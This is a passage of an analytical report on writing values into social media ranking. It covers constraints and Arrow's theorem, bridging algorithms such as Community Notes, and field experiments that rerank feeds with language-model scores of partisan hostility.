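That freedom has a risk. Someone could leave a musical career for a legal career slightly worse than the one she first turned down, and then leave law for a musical career slightly worse than her original one. Neither move is to a worse option, but she ends up worse off than she began. A team that approves every change that seems no worse than the current ranking could make the same mistake. Comparing the latest version with the original, as well as with last month's, would help to catch it.

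### Constraints and thresholds

Raz also describes values that people refuse to trade. Most people would be indignant if someone offered them money to leave their spouse for a month. He argues that refusing to put a price on companionship is part of having such a relationship, but he does not claim that companionship is worth more than any sum of money.

Weights work badly here because they let a large enough gain on one value offset any loss on another. If a post loses 1,000 points for containing a credible threat against a child, enough predicted engagement will still outweigh the penalty. A platform can instead apply a constraint that excludes such posts before it compares scores, however popular they would be. It can also set thresholds, such as accepting only feeds that score at least 3 for both news and calm. Only the mixed feed meets both thresholds among the three in the earlier table.

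Constraints still require choosing numbers. A threshold of 3 for calm excludes a feed that scores 2.9 for calm and 50 for news, and several strict thresholds together may exclude every feed. Companies may also relax thresholds, as Cunningham found with the guardrails that teams are supposed to respect. But unlike a low weight in a sum, a threshold reserves some room for a value that would otherwise always be traded away.

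### Arrow's theorem

Even if every person and every value can rank all the options, the rankings may not combine into one. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved this in 1951, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out his conditions in their modern form:

1. The method works whatever the individual rankings are.
2. It always produces an overall ranking, possibly with ties, and never a circle.
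3. If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the overall ranking.
4. There is no dictator, a person whose strict preferences always prevail.
5. The order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

With more than two options, no method meets all five. Majority voting, for example, fails the second. *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* (Hedden and Nebel, 2024) explains that the same mathematics applies if each "voter" is a value. Suppose relevance ranks three posts P, Q, R, courtesy ranks them Q, R, P, and novelty ranks them R, P, Q. Two of the three values put P above Q, two put Q above R, and two put R above P, so majority voting gives no top post. A dictator here would be a single value, such as engagement, that settles every comparison on which it has a preference.

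Dropping a condition helps but has drawbacks. The Borda count, for example, gives each option points for its place in every ranking and adds up the points. It breaks the fifth condition, so the order of two posts can depend on a third, and authors might post filler to push a rival's post down.

The first condition is too strong in some cases. Suppose people disagree only about how much politics a shared front page should contain, and each person likes the page less the further it is from their favourite amount. If the number of voters is odd, majority voting then always gives a consistent order, with the median voter's favourite on top. But a consistent order is not necessarily plural, since people at either end may get little of what they want.

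The most important way around Arrow's theorem is to use more information than rankings contain. If people grade options as good, acceptable or poor, a platform can order them by their median grade, which meets suitably adapted versions of all five conditions when the number of people is odd. Arrow acknowledged late in life that his theorem did not cover methods that use grades. However, the grades must mean the same thing to everyone. If one person's "acceptable" is another's "good", a closely related impossibility result can apply.

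Platforms' models predict probabilities, which contain more information than rankings. A weighted sum of these probabilities avoids Arrow's result, so the theorem does not show that a value function is impossible, but it does show that the platform needs to know how much a gain in one value matters compared with a loss in another. A prediction that 5% of readers will reply and 10% will be offended does not include that information, so someone has to supply it by setting the weights. *Multidimensional welfare aggregation* makes the similar point that when wellbeing has several dimensions, good methods of aggregation depend on whether welfare is comparable across dimensions as well as across people.

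The measures may also use different types of scale. A 20% chance of a reply is twice a 10% chance, but a survey answer of 4 out of 5 may mean only that the person liked the post more than one she rated 3. Hedden and Nebel discuss Anna Khmelnitskaya's theorem that several plausible requirements for combining different types of scale cannot all hold. They reply that the theorem relies on too strict a view of what measurement allows, though they do not recommend a particular way of combining the scales. They also point out that two obvious methods have problems, since treating a rich measure as only a ranking loses information and turning a ranking into numbers is arbitrary. Facebook similarly discarded information when it reduced its five-point survey about videos to a yes or no.

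Arrow's problem arises only where people must share one ranking, such as the order of comments under a post. Giving each person a separate feed avoids conflict between people, but one person's values may still produce a cycle, with post A above B, B above C, and C above A.

### Value capture

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen warns of value capture, which can happen once a score is in use. A person with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers simple, usually numerical versions of them, and starts to be guided by those versions. For example, a scientist might join a social network to explain her research, and after a year choose her topics by how many likes she expects them to get.

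Value capture is easy to confuse with Goodhart's law. Under Goodhart's law, the measure stops tracking a goal that people still hold, so they can notice the gap and complain. In value capture, people change their goal to match the measure, which closes the gap. Nguyen objects that the person has handed over part of the work of deciding what matters to her, and that institutions design their numbers to suit many people, not her in particular.

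Readers never see the score that orders their feed, so it is unlikely to directly change what they value. But authors see likes and views, and staff see daily active users, and these metrics may change what they value. For example, an engineer who joined a company to help people stay in touch may come to judge each week by whether daily active users rose.

Constraints and thresholds give some protection here too. A team that must also keep enough local news in the feed has a constant reminder that its main metric does not cover the feed's whole purpose. But a threshold is also a number, and the team may come to care more about meeting it than about whether anyone learns what the council is doing. Written reasons for each threshold and regular conversations with users would be harder to reduce to a target.

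Nguyen's argument also does not show that every such change is bad. Someone who starts walking more because of a step counter may be glad of it, and people have always picked up values from their surroundings. But it is hard to tell the good changes from the bad ones. If the scientist now wants likes, she will say in a survey that she is satisfied when they go up, and only a record of what she wanted before she joined would reveal the change.

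## Does ranking by approval across opposing groups preserve disagreement?

Most platforms count a like the same whether it comes from an author's allies or her opponents. Bridging instead ranks an item higher when people who usually disagree with each other approve of it. This could reward arguments that opponents respect, but it could also make subjects on which the groups can't agree harder to find.

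### Groups and approval

Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, use "bridging" for the broad goal of increasing understanding and trust across divides so that people can argue productively, deliberate or cooperate. No platform can measure that directly. They find one proxy particularly promising, "diverse approval", which an item earns when people who would normally disagree with its author approve of it. They are more doubtful about simply showing people more posts from the other side, because some research suggests this can make relations worse.

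A platform can infer the groups from behaviour. Polis, an online consultation tool used in Taiwan, asks people to agree with, disagree with or pass on each other's statements. The software places people with similar votes near each other on a map, sorts them into two to five clusters, and highlights statements with support across clusters. Other systems place people along a continuous line without boundaries. In both cases, someone still has to decide whether a division matters. Ovadya and Thorburn contrast deep political divides with the harmless one between librarians and people who like fishing.

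People can express approval through a like, a vote or a survey answer without agreeing with the content. An opponent can find a comment fair and still reject its conclusion. YourView, an Australian site that ran before the 2013 election, rated contributors' credibility mainly by how much support their comments got from people who disagreed with them. Support from credible opponents counted for more.

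Bridging differs from ranking by popularity because a post can be very popular with only one side. It also differs from moderating tone with a toxicity score, which depends on a post's words. Bridging depends on who likes the post, so one full of swearing can do well if both sides value it.

### How Community Notes scores a note

The best-documented bridging system is Community Notes, which Twitter launched in 2021 as Birdwatch. Contributors write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Software then selects which notes the public sees. Meta now has a similar feature on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. These systems select notes rather than rank posts, so evidence about them applies only partly to feeds.

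Twitter's own researchers, Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, published the formula in *Birdwatch* (2022). It predicts each rating as a sum:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

- μ is the general mean, a baseline for all ratings.
- i_u is the rater's leniency.
- i_n is the note's own quality term.
- f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on a learned axis. Their product is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.

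The software has no data on anyone's politics. It uses only the ratings, and searches for the values that reproduce them with the smallest squared error. Whether a note appears depends only on its quality term, which must be at least 0.40. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the same formula and threshold as the core of the system, to which X has since added other rules.

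Suppose 100 people rate three notes. A majority of 80 have a position of +1 and a minority of 20 have a position of −1. All have average leniency, and the general mean is 0.20.

| Note | Average from the 80 | Average from the 20 | Overall average | Quality term | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority's favourite | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.80 | 0.30 | Hidden |
| Moderately approved by both | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.50 | Shown |
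| Minority's complaint | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.30 | Hidden |

The quality term here is the midpoint of the two sides' averages minus the overall mean, so the size of each side doesn't affect it. A popularity ranking would put the majority's favourite first, but only the note with moderate approval from both sides reaches the threshold.

The table omits the penalty that the real system applies to large values when fitting the formula. In 2022, the penalty on the quality term was five times the penalty on the positions. This matters when only one side has rated a note. If the 80 all call a note helpful and the 20 have not voted, the ratings are 0.80 above the general mean, and either quality or partisanship could explain the gap. The fit assigns about 0.67 to the match between raters and note and only 0.13 to quality, so the note stays hidden until some opponents approve of it.

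### Do people learn more from the selected notes?

Twitter compared this method with its earlier rule, which required at least 84% of raters to call a note helpful. In a December 2021 survey, people who saw notes chosen by the new method were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note. The figure was 22% for notes chosen by the old rule. Twitter had used that survey to choose its algorithm, so a second survey in April 2022, which found 26%, gives a safer estimate of the new method's effect.

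Compared with the baselines, the new method also raised the share of people who found notes helpful, by about 3 percentage points among Democrats and 10 among Republicans. In live tests, users who saw a note on a tweet were 25% to 34% less likely to like or retweet that tweet. This is good evidence that notes that pass the test inform readers, but it does not show how many informative notes fail it.

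Facebook found something similar for comments in a 2020 internal study cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Comments that attracted a politically diverse audience tended to be of much higher quality than those that attracted a uniform one. The signs of quality included less engagement with bullying and more "affiliative, helpful, and respectful language". Several other platforms have built measures of diverse engagement, and workshop participants generally thought that these rose with quality. But Facebook's signs of quality describe how people treat each other, and commenters could meet them by avoiding the dispute altogether.

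### Most notes never appear

*From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) found that, over four years, 87.7% of notes never left the category "needs more ratings" and only 8.3% became helpful. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) followed 437,396 notes from the programme's public launch on 11 November 2022 to July 2024. X displayed 10.0% of them, and 30.2% of the displayed notes later disappeared.

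Some notes may disappear because of organised campaigns. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a note that refuted an unsupported story about Jacqueline Kennedy and gained helpful status in about three hours. An account called Shadow of Ezra then asked its 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and the note lost that status after about a day. The timing is suspicious but does not prove that the subscribers caused the change.

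Notes that do appear often come late. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found a median of 6.2 hours between a note being written and being approved. ISD's *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) reported a median delay of more than 15 hours, measured from the misleading post. Alimohammadi and colleagues cite research in which posts got about 50% fewer reposts if a note arrived within 12 hours, but less than 10% fewer if it arrived after about 48 hours.

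Disagreement keeps some notes hidden, but many simply get too few ratings. In *Community Notes* (2025), a comparison across languages, 42 of the 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes had no helpful note. The shortage of raters is getting worse. Between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, the number of submitted notes grew 1.59 times while ratings per note fell by 35%, according to *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026). AI has made notes much easier to produce, and eight bots now write half of those on X, according to a headline from Indicator, which follows the trend in its *AI Community Notes tracker*. The formula may also delay notes. In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out that once the model has accounted for ideology, it gives every rater equal influence on the quality estimate, however good their judgement.

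But a lack of ratings does not explain everything, since many posts that attract a lot of notes still have no helpful one. In the three days before the American election of 2024, fewer than 6% of about 15,000 notes reached helpful status, according to Poynter (2024). Only about 13% of the notes concerned the election, and the top-rated ones addressed questions such as whether French has a word for "toes". Wojcik and colleagues had warned that the system might work best on trivial topics, although they had seen it produce good notes on contentious ones.

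In what ISD calls a "paradox of consensus", people may trust Community Notes because X shows so few of them. If so, showing more notes on divisive subjects could reduce that trust.

### A complaint that only a minority accepts

In the earlier table, the minority's complaint and the majority's favourite have the same quality term. Suppose the complaint is a justified note on a post claiming that a town's police treat everyone alike. The note cites records showing that they stop members of one ethnic group far more often. Members of that group find the note helpful, and everyone else dismisses it. The model cannot distinguish whether the 80 reject the note because it is wrong or because it is unwelcome, so it treats the complaint as partisan.

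This note still needs fewer helpful ratings from the majority under bridging than it would under a vote. To reach a quality term of 0.40, it needs an average rating of 0.20 from the majority, so 16 of the 80 must call it helpful. It would need 31 of them to win a simple majority of all 100 raters, and 64 to pass Twitter's old 84% rule. Bridging therefore stops a majority from winning by numbers alone, but it also lets either side block a note by rejecting it almost unanimously. In politics, the blocked notes will often be the ones that matter most. This is close to Mouffe's complaint that every consensus excludes somebody.

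The software does measure the disagreement. If its axis separated Muslim raters from others, the match term in a model like this one could distinguish the earlier remark about headscarves from the joke with the same average rating, because the groups split over the remark. Community Notes estimates this term for every note but doesn't use it when deciding what to display. A platform could use it to show some divisive notes with a label saying that raters disagree along group lines.

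Some critics object to the goal of bridging itself. Ovadya and Thorburn acknowledge the arguments that people should not try to bridge a divide with groups that do not respect human rights, and that destructive conflict sometimes drives social change. A campaign against an injustice may offend most people for years before it persuades them, and a feed that promoted only what both sides already approved of would do little to help it during that time.

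### Divisions that one axis leaves out

Twitter's researchers used a single axis because they had little data and adding a second hardly improved predictions, reducing the error from 0.076 to 0.073. That is a sensible statistical reason, but a division that affects few ratings can still be very important to a small group.

Suppose left and right are equally large, and nine-tenths of each side approve of a note that slanders a small religion. The remaining tenth, who object, are the religion's members. The average rating is 0.9 on both sides, so with the same general mean as before, the quality term is 0.70 and the note appears. If the learned axis had separated members of the religion from everyone else, the averages would have been 0 and 1, the quality term 0.30, and the note would have stayed hidden.

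Ovadya and Thorburn recognise this danger and give the example of people on the left and right who share a prejudice against a disadvantaged minority. For the same reason, post D from the earlier example, the courteous essay against a religious minority's right to vote, could do well in a bridging feed. Ovadya and Thorburn suggest limiting what a system may bridge. Those limits would have to come from somewhere other than the approval ratings, because the problem doesn't show up in them.

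The axis may also fit some countries better than others, since parties in many places compete along more than one political dimension. Where people disagree about both taxes and national independence, for example, a note might need approval from both sides of the tax debate but only one side of the independence debate. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) compared the axis with established political dimensions in 13 countries.

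### Why contributors may avoid contested subjects

In September 2022 Twitter began raising contributors' standing when their ratings matched a note's final status and lowering it when they didn't. New contributors need enough standing before they can write notes, and writers lose that right if at least three of their last five notes end up with the status "not helpful".

Alimohammadi and colleagues think that this rule taught people to conform. They reran the algorithm on the public data and compared the periods before and after 1 October 2022:

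| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Raters on the minority side of the axis | 41.6% | 36.2% |
| Correlation between the rater–note match and the rating, for 1,202 continuing users | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| Annotated tweets whose first note became helpful, controversial topics | 6.1% | 12.6% |
| The same, other topics | 6.2% | 19.9% |

Twitter relaxed its definition of "helpful" at about the same time, which explains why success rates rose for all topics. But they rose much less for controversial topics, and the share of newly annotated tweets on those topics fell by 3.4 percentage points. Minority raters moved away from controversial notes more than other raters did.

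A more hopeful explanation for the fall in the correlation is that raters became fairer and relied less on their own side's view. The timing also makes the cause hard to isolate, because Elon Musk bought Twitter in late October and Community Notes opened to the wider public in November. Following the same 1,202 users rules out newcomers as the cause of their change, but not other events that affected everybody, so conformity is plausible but unproven.

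The rule's direct penalties are also milder than they seem. A note that divides the two sides usually stays undecided, so it does not count against its author or its raters. A rule that X added in February 2025 can make a note "not helpful" if raters on both sides dislike it, with at least three raters from each side, but dislike from only one side doesn't trigger that rule. The stronger incentive is speed, because notes on easy subjects get verdicts, and therefore give contributors standing, much faster than notes on hard ones.

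The platform could fix this problem without giving up bridging, because the problem comes from how it treats contributors. Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose behaviour is consistent, even if they consistently disagree with the majority. The software would fit the usual formula, measure how far each person's ratings depart from its predictions, and then refit it with less weight on erratic raters. In tests on later data, this reduced the average prediction error by 5.7%, though better prediction does not necessarily mean better notes. Minority raters would also no longer have a reason to guess what the majority will say.

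### How a bridging system could keep more disagreement

A feed can make bridging one term in its value function rather than a requirement, as Ovadya and Thorburn suggest. A post that divides people then loses a bonus but can still be shown if it scores well on other terms. This partly answers the minority objection, provided that some other term rewards what the minority's post offers. If the only other term is engagement, the divisive posts that are still shown will be the most provocative ones.

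Platforms can also redefine the groups for each topic. According to Community Notes' *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025), a revision of X's public documentation, the software sorts some posts into topics and fits a separate model to the ratings for each, so two people can be opponents on one topic and allies on another. X also runs separate models for regions where the programme is well established and regions where it is new. But each topic has less data, and X found that its usual filter on raters removed too many ratings for the topic models to reach confident predictions. Each topic model also has the same design as the main one, so a small group spread across both sides of a topic's axis can still go unnoticed.

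The most direct way to protect disagreement is to ask people to approve posts for the quality of their arguments, not their conclusions. Suppose a platform ranks each post by its engagement score plus its approval from whichever of two opposing groups likes it less. The table applies this to the toy feed, with invented answers to two questions.

| Post | Engagement | "Do you like this?" | Total | "Does it make a good case?" | Total |
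|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, angry testimony | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| B, pet photo | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| C, calm unpopular case | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The pet photo easily ranks first when the platform asks people what they like. Ovadya and Thorburn likewise warn that diverse approval may mostly promote cat videos. Both contested posts rank above the photo when the platform instead asks about the argument each post makes.

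People may find it hard to judge fairly whether an argument is good when they reject its conclusion. Community Notes already asks raters whether a note is helpful, not whether they agree with it, and Wojcik and colleagues still found most notes highly polarised. One ranking in Stray and colleagues' field trial avoided biased raters by having a language model judge whether posts would be "valuable, interesting, and engaging" to both average Republicans and average Democrats, but that replaces people's judgement with a prediction of it. A platform could first test its question by counting how many people call an argument good while rejecting its conclusion, since the question still measures agreement if hardly anyone does.

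## What happens when social values are written into the ranking function?

Bridging relies on readers' approval, so it promotes a value only when approval correlates with that value. Some researchers instead define the value in words, have a language model score every post against the definition, and rank posts by score. Most of their experiments concern one value, reducing hostility between US Democrats and Republicans. The new rankings seem to have reduced that hostility slightly, though critics question whether it is the right thing to reduce.

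### From a survey scale to a ranking score

Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, start from a measure that social scientists have already tested. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose an established scale. Theirs measures "anti-democratic attitudes" with eight variables: dislike of the opposing party, support for undemocratic practices, support for partisan violence, support for undemocratic candidates, opposition to cooperation between the parties, distrust of people in general, reluctance to befriend opponents, and biased judgement of politically charged facts. An earlier study of 32,059 people had used it to compare 25 ways of changing such attitudes.
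2. Turn the scale into a codebook for posts. The original questions are about people, so the researchers asked how far a post would promote each attitude in its readers, and rated this from 1 to 3.
3. Give the codebook to a language model as written instructions.
4. Add up the eight ratings, for a total between 8 and 24, and rank posts with high totals lower.

Anyone who reads the instructions can dispute them, which is harder to do with a model that has learned a value from thousands of labelled examples. The rule for dislike of the opposing party, for instance, scores posts on partisan name-calling and "emotion or exaggeration". A post gets a 1 if it has neither, a 2 if it has one and a 3 if it has both. The angry first-hand testimony in the earlier toy feed would get at least a 2 for its emotion, even if it never mentioned a party.

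The rule for support for undemocratic practices has a bigger problem because it gives no rating to a calm, courteous post in favour of ignoring an election result. A post gets a 3 if it supports undemocratic practices, calls opponents names and is emotional or exaggerated. It gets a 2 if it supports nothing undemocratic but calls opponents names or is emotional or exaggerated. Jia and colleagues expect others to refine the codebook, and the missing rating would be easy to add. But the gap resembles the weakness of toxicity scores, which penalise angry language more reliably than polite contempt.

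### Three studies on a mock feed

In their first test of the idea, Jia and colleagues had two researchers, rather than a language model, rate 405 political Facebook posts. The team then recruited 1,380 Americans who identified with or leaned towards one of the two parties. Most read 60 of the posts on an imitation social network, in one of six arrangements, and the rest saw no posts. Everyone then rated the opposing party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

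| Feed | Warmth towards the opposing party, compared with an engagement-ranked feed |
|---|---|
| Posts with high scores at the bottom | +5.0 degrees |
| Posts with high scores replaced | +4.5 |
| Posts with high scores behind a warning | +3.2 (not significant) |
| Balanced between liberal and conservative posts | +1.0 (not significant) |
| Newest posts first | +4.8 |
| No feed | +8.1 |

Chronological order, which needs no language model, did about as well as the new ranking. People who read nothing felt warmest, though not significantly warmer than readers of the reranked feed. The ranking therefore seems to have avoided some of the harm of an engagement-ranked political feed, without making people friendlier than if they had read no politics.

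Readers thought the warnings threatened free speech, but they had no such concern about the feeds that moved or replaced posts. This may only mean that people object to interventions they can see. None of the feeds changed support for undemocratic practices, such as closing polling stations in areas that vote for the other party.

In the second study, GPT-4 rated 200 of the posts using the same codebook. Its totals correlated with the human totals at 0.75, which is high for this kind of task. It did worst on support for undemocratic practices, where its agreement with the humans was slightly below chance. The humans had given 99% of the posts the lowest rating on that variable, and GPT-4's ratings differed from theirs on more than a quarter of the posts. The total was still useful because the other variables accounted for most of the differences between posts.

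The third study repeated the experiment with 558 new people and compared an engagement feed with two reranked feeds, one based on human ratings and one on GPT-4's. The GPT-4 feed reduced hostility by 5.5 degrees, or 0.25 standard deviations (SD), almost the same as the feed based on human ratings. This replication is important because the first study made 21 comparisons between pairs of feeds and its published p-values look uncorrected, while the effect in the third study was significant after correction.

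Participants spent about as long on the reranked feeds as on the engagement feed. But they were paid to read 60 posts, so the time they took is weak evidence of whether they would choose to come back. The reranked feeds also sorted posts by the hostility score alone, so the studies do not show how to weigh that score against engagement.

### Reranking live feeds on X

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) applied the method to people's own feeds, in the ten-day experiment on X whose effects on mood came up earlier. *Science* published the study in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. Participants installed a browser extension that sent each batch of posts from X to the researchers' server, where a language model counted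 how many of the eight attitudes each political post expressed. Posts that expressed at least four counted as hostile. These made up a third of the political posts and about a tenth of all posts in people's feeds.

The study took place in the summer of 2024, and the researchers did not change the feeds for the first three days. In one experiment, the extension then moved hostile posts far down the feed. In the other, it added about eleven hostile posts a day that matched the reader's politics. Each experiment had its own control group.

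| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 727 | 529 |
| Change in hostile posts seen | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the opposing party afterwards | +2.1 degrees (95% interval 0.2 to 4.1) | −2.5 degrees (−4.8 to −0.2) |
| Anger while reading, from 0 to 100 | −5.1 | +5.1 |

The two experiments moved feelings by similar amounts in opposite directions, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Three-quarters of the participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, so not many could have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. But both intervals nearly reach zero, so the true effects could be very small. The effect on anger had also disappeared by the final survey.

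Piccardi and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on likes, reposts or time spent, but the study could have missed a substantial one. People who saw more hostile posts reposted 1.07% of what they saw, compared with 0.52% in the control group, and even this difference was not statistically significant.

"We didn't remove anything," Jia, who also worked on this study, told Northeastern Global News, citing concerns about censorship. Readers could still find the hostile posts if they scrolled far enough, but they saw 91% fewer of them.

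### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

The largest test so far is the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the field trial whose wellbeing results appear in earlier sections. Stray and colleagues held a competition for new ranking algorithms, judged by a panel of academics. The trial tested three algorithms from the competition and two more that the organisers chose. It ran from September 2024 to February 2025, a period that included the presidential election, and had 9,386 American participants. A browser extension applied one of the five algorithms to each participant's Facebook, X and Reddit feeds, except in the control group, which saw the platforms' usual order.

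- Uprank Bridging reordered posts and comments by the average of six scores from Jigsaw's classifiers: reasoning, curiosity, compassion, respect, shared interests and personal stories.
- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic used the same average and subtracted scores for undesirable qualities.
- Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of posts, mostly with ones that defied political stereotypes, such as a report that Texas produces more solar energy than California.
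- Diverse Approval replaced posts about political and social issues with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value.
- Add News inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets, with a quarter from the left, half from the centre and a quarter from the right.

The second ranker shows how a value function can contain several social values. Its formula is:

score = *B* − ½*P* − ½*T*

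*B* is the average of the six desirable qualities. *P* combines fearmongering, stereotyping and a third term that averages scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation (treating people as inferior or as outsiders). *T* averages toxicity, insults, threats and attacks on identity. The table applies the formula to three posts from the earlier examples, using invented scores.

| Post | *B* | *P* | *T* | Score |
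|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry testimony | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Calm argument for an unpopular view | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Polite essay against a minority's right to vote | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.20 |

With *B* alone, the testimony nearly ties with the calm argument because it gets credit for telling a personal story. Adding the penalties puts the testimony far behind the calm argument. The polite essay comes last, although it ranked first in the earlier example, which used only a toxicity penalty. Scores for stereotyping and alienation can detect contempt expressed without rude words.

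The developers had to drop some classifiers. One for "nuance" turned out to measure mostly comment length, and one for profanity often flagged constructive posts. Neither reordering formula included predicted engagement, but engagement still influenced the results because the extension could only rearrange the 50 or so posts that each platform had already selected.

The next table gives the effects on affective polarization, on an index of people's experiences on the platforms, and on daily minutes of use. The polarization index combines the thermometer with questions about how comfortable people are having friends from each party. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level.

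| Ranker | Polarization (SD) | Experience (SD) | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
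| All five together | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | +0.32* | −0.20* |

As part of the drop in polarization, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, or less than 4% of the average gap of about 40 degrees. Stray and colleagues calculate that this reverses about two and a half years of growth in the United States, where the gap widened by about 0.6 degrees a year over four decades.

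The index of people's experiences is based on whether they said that, in the past two weeks, they had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, seen something that affected them badly or seen something bad for the world. It fell mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Stray and colleagues don't know why these rankers lowered it, but they point out that news can be depressing and that both rankers added posts from accounts people had not chosen to follow. Challenging Stereotypes also removed posts that people may have valued.

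As with wellbeing, the trial found no significant effect on empathy with the other side, support for partisan violence or knowledge of the news. The last result is surprising because the team designed Add News to inform people, yet its users did no better than the control group at telling real headlines from false ones.

### How strong is the evidence?

Stray and colleagues registered ten primary outcomes in advance and report effects on three: polarization, user experience and time on the platforms. A study that tests ten unrelated outcomes at the 5% level has a 40% chance of finding at least one significant effect even if nothing has changed. In *Dependent Variables*, an early page for entrants to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the team said it would correct for this, but it mentions no correction in the published analysis.

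The simplest correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.5% for ten outcomes. Judging by the published standard errors, the polarization result has a p-value of about 2% and would fail, while the worsening of people's experiences, at about 0.2%, would pass. By this strict standard, the trial gives better evidence of a drawback than of a benefit.

That standard is probably too strict for polarization, which was the main target of four of the five rankers. All five estimates also point in the same direction, as does the experiment on X, but the five are not independent because the rankers share a control group. The rankers most likely reduced polarization slightly, though the evidence is weaker than one would expect from a trial of this size.

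The trial's public registration, *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev 2024), defines the time outcome as total time across the three platforms. That total fell by 0.19 minutes a day, which is not significant at the 5% level. Stafford, in *Another algorithm is possible*, points out that use fell on two of the three platforms, although the paper's title refers to reducing polarization "without Sacrificing Engagement". He suggests that X may have become so infuriating that a calmer feed was a relief. This is a guess, and the trial's organisers say they cannot explain the pattern.

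Even the increase on X may not apply to all five rankers. On every platform, the pooled effect on time is almost identical to the effect for the two rankers that used Jigsaw's scores. On X, the pooled effect is 0.32 minutes, but a simple average of the five effects would be 0.13. This may be because the statistical model compares people on the same date who are equally far into the trial. The other three rankers started about a month later, so they may have contributed little to the estimate.

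Participants averaged about three minutes a day on X in their desktop browsers, so an extra 0.32 minutes is an increase of about a tenth. If outsiders with a browser extension could increase use while reducing hostility, X's own ranking was probably not the best available, even by commercial standards. But time spent is only a proxy for retention, and the trial's reported results do not include retention itself.

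The extension could not change feeds on phones, so it probably had a smaller effect than a full change would. In *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's organisers predict larger effects if a whole platform adopts such a ranking, because less polarized people would share less polarizing posts, and politicians and journalists would adapt to the new incentives.

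Authors who learn that the ranking rewards compassion and personal stories might also put a touching anecdote at the top of an attack. The trial could not measure such reactions because too few readers had altered feeds. The team collected 1.2 million posts and comments by participants but has not yet reported how their writing changed.

### Why did Meta's 2020 experiments find no change?

During the 2020 election, researchers working with Meta tested several changes to Facebook and Instagram. They put feeds in chronological order, reduced reshared posts, showed fewer posts from sources that shared the user's politics, and removed political advertisements. According to Stray and colleagues, none of these changes had a detectable effect on polarization or other political attitudes.

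The most likely reason is that Meta's experiments and the later ones changed different things. A chronological feed can be as hostile as a ranked one if the user follows hostile accounts, and a post from the other side can be insulting. The later experiments selected posts by their content.

The amount of politics in the feeds may also matter, because a ranking can do little about political hostility in a feed with almost no political posts. Jia and colleagues cite an estimate that such posts make up about 2% of Facebook feeds, but their mock feed contained only political posts. In the X experiment, 32% of the posts participants saw during the first three days were political, after the researchers had excluded people whose feeds contained less than 5%.

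The results may also be compatible because the effects are so small. A simple comparison of two equal groups would need about 21,500 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.027 SD. Comparing people with their own earlier answers, as the Prosocial Ranking Challenge did, requires fewer people. If Meta's changes had effects of this size, the experiments could easily have failed to detect them.

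Chronological order reduced hostility by almost five degrees in the mock feed, but had no detectable effect on affective polarization on Facebook, Instagram and X. Reranking also produced smaller gains on real platforms, about two degrees compared with five in the mock feed. Every version of the mock feed drew on the same small stock of political posts, and participants answered questions right after reading. The mock feed was useful for testing whether a language model could replace human raters, but it is a poor guide to how much a real feed would change people.

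### Is lower polarization a neutral aim?

The aim of reducing hostility between parties has wide support. Jia and colleagues cite a survey in which over 80% of people in both parties were concerned about growing division. Stray and colleagues list reasons for the aim, including research that links hostility between parties to intolerance, lower social trust and worse government. A platform that reduced this hostility without helping either party might seem to be a neutral mediator.

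Critics object that this treats unequal sides as equivalent. A feeling thermometer records how coldly people feel towards a party but not whether they have a good reason. Suppose one party tries to take the vote away from a religious minority, and members of the minority dislike the party for it. A ranking that makes them feel warmer towards the party reduces measured polarization, and so does one that makes the party's supporters feel warmer towards the minority's allies. The first ranking could work by showing the minority less news about what the party is doing.

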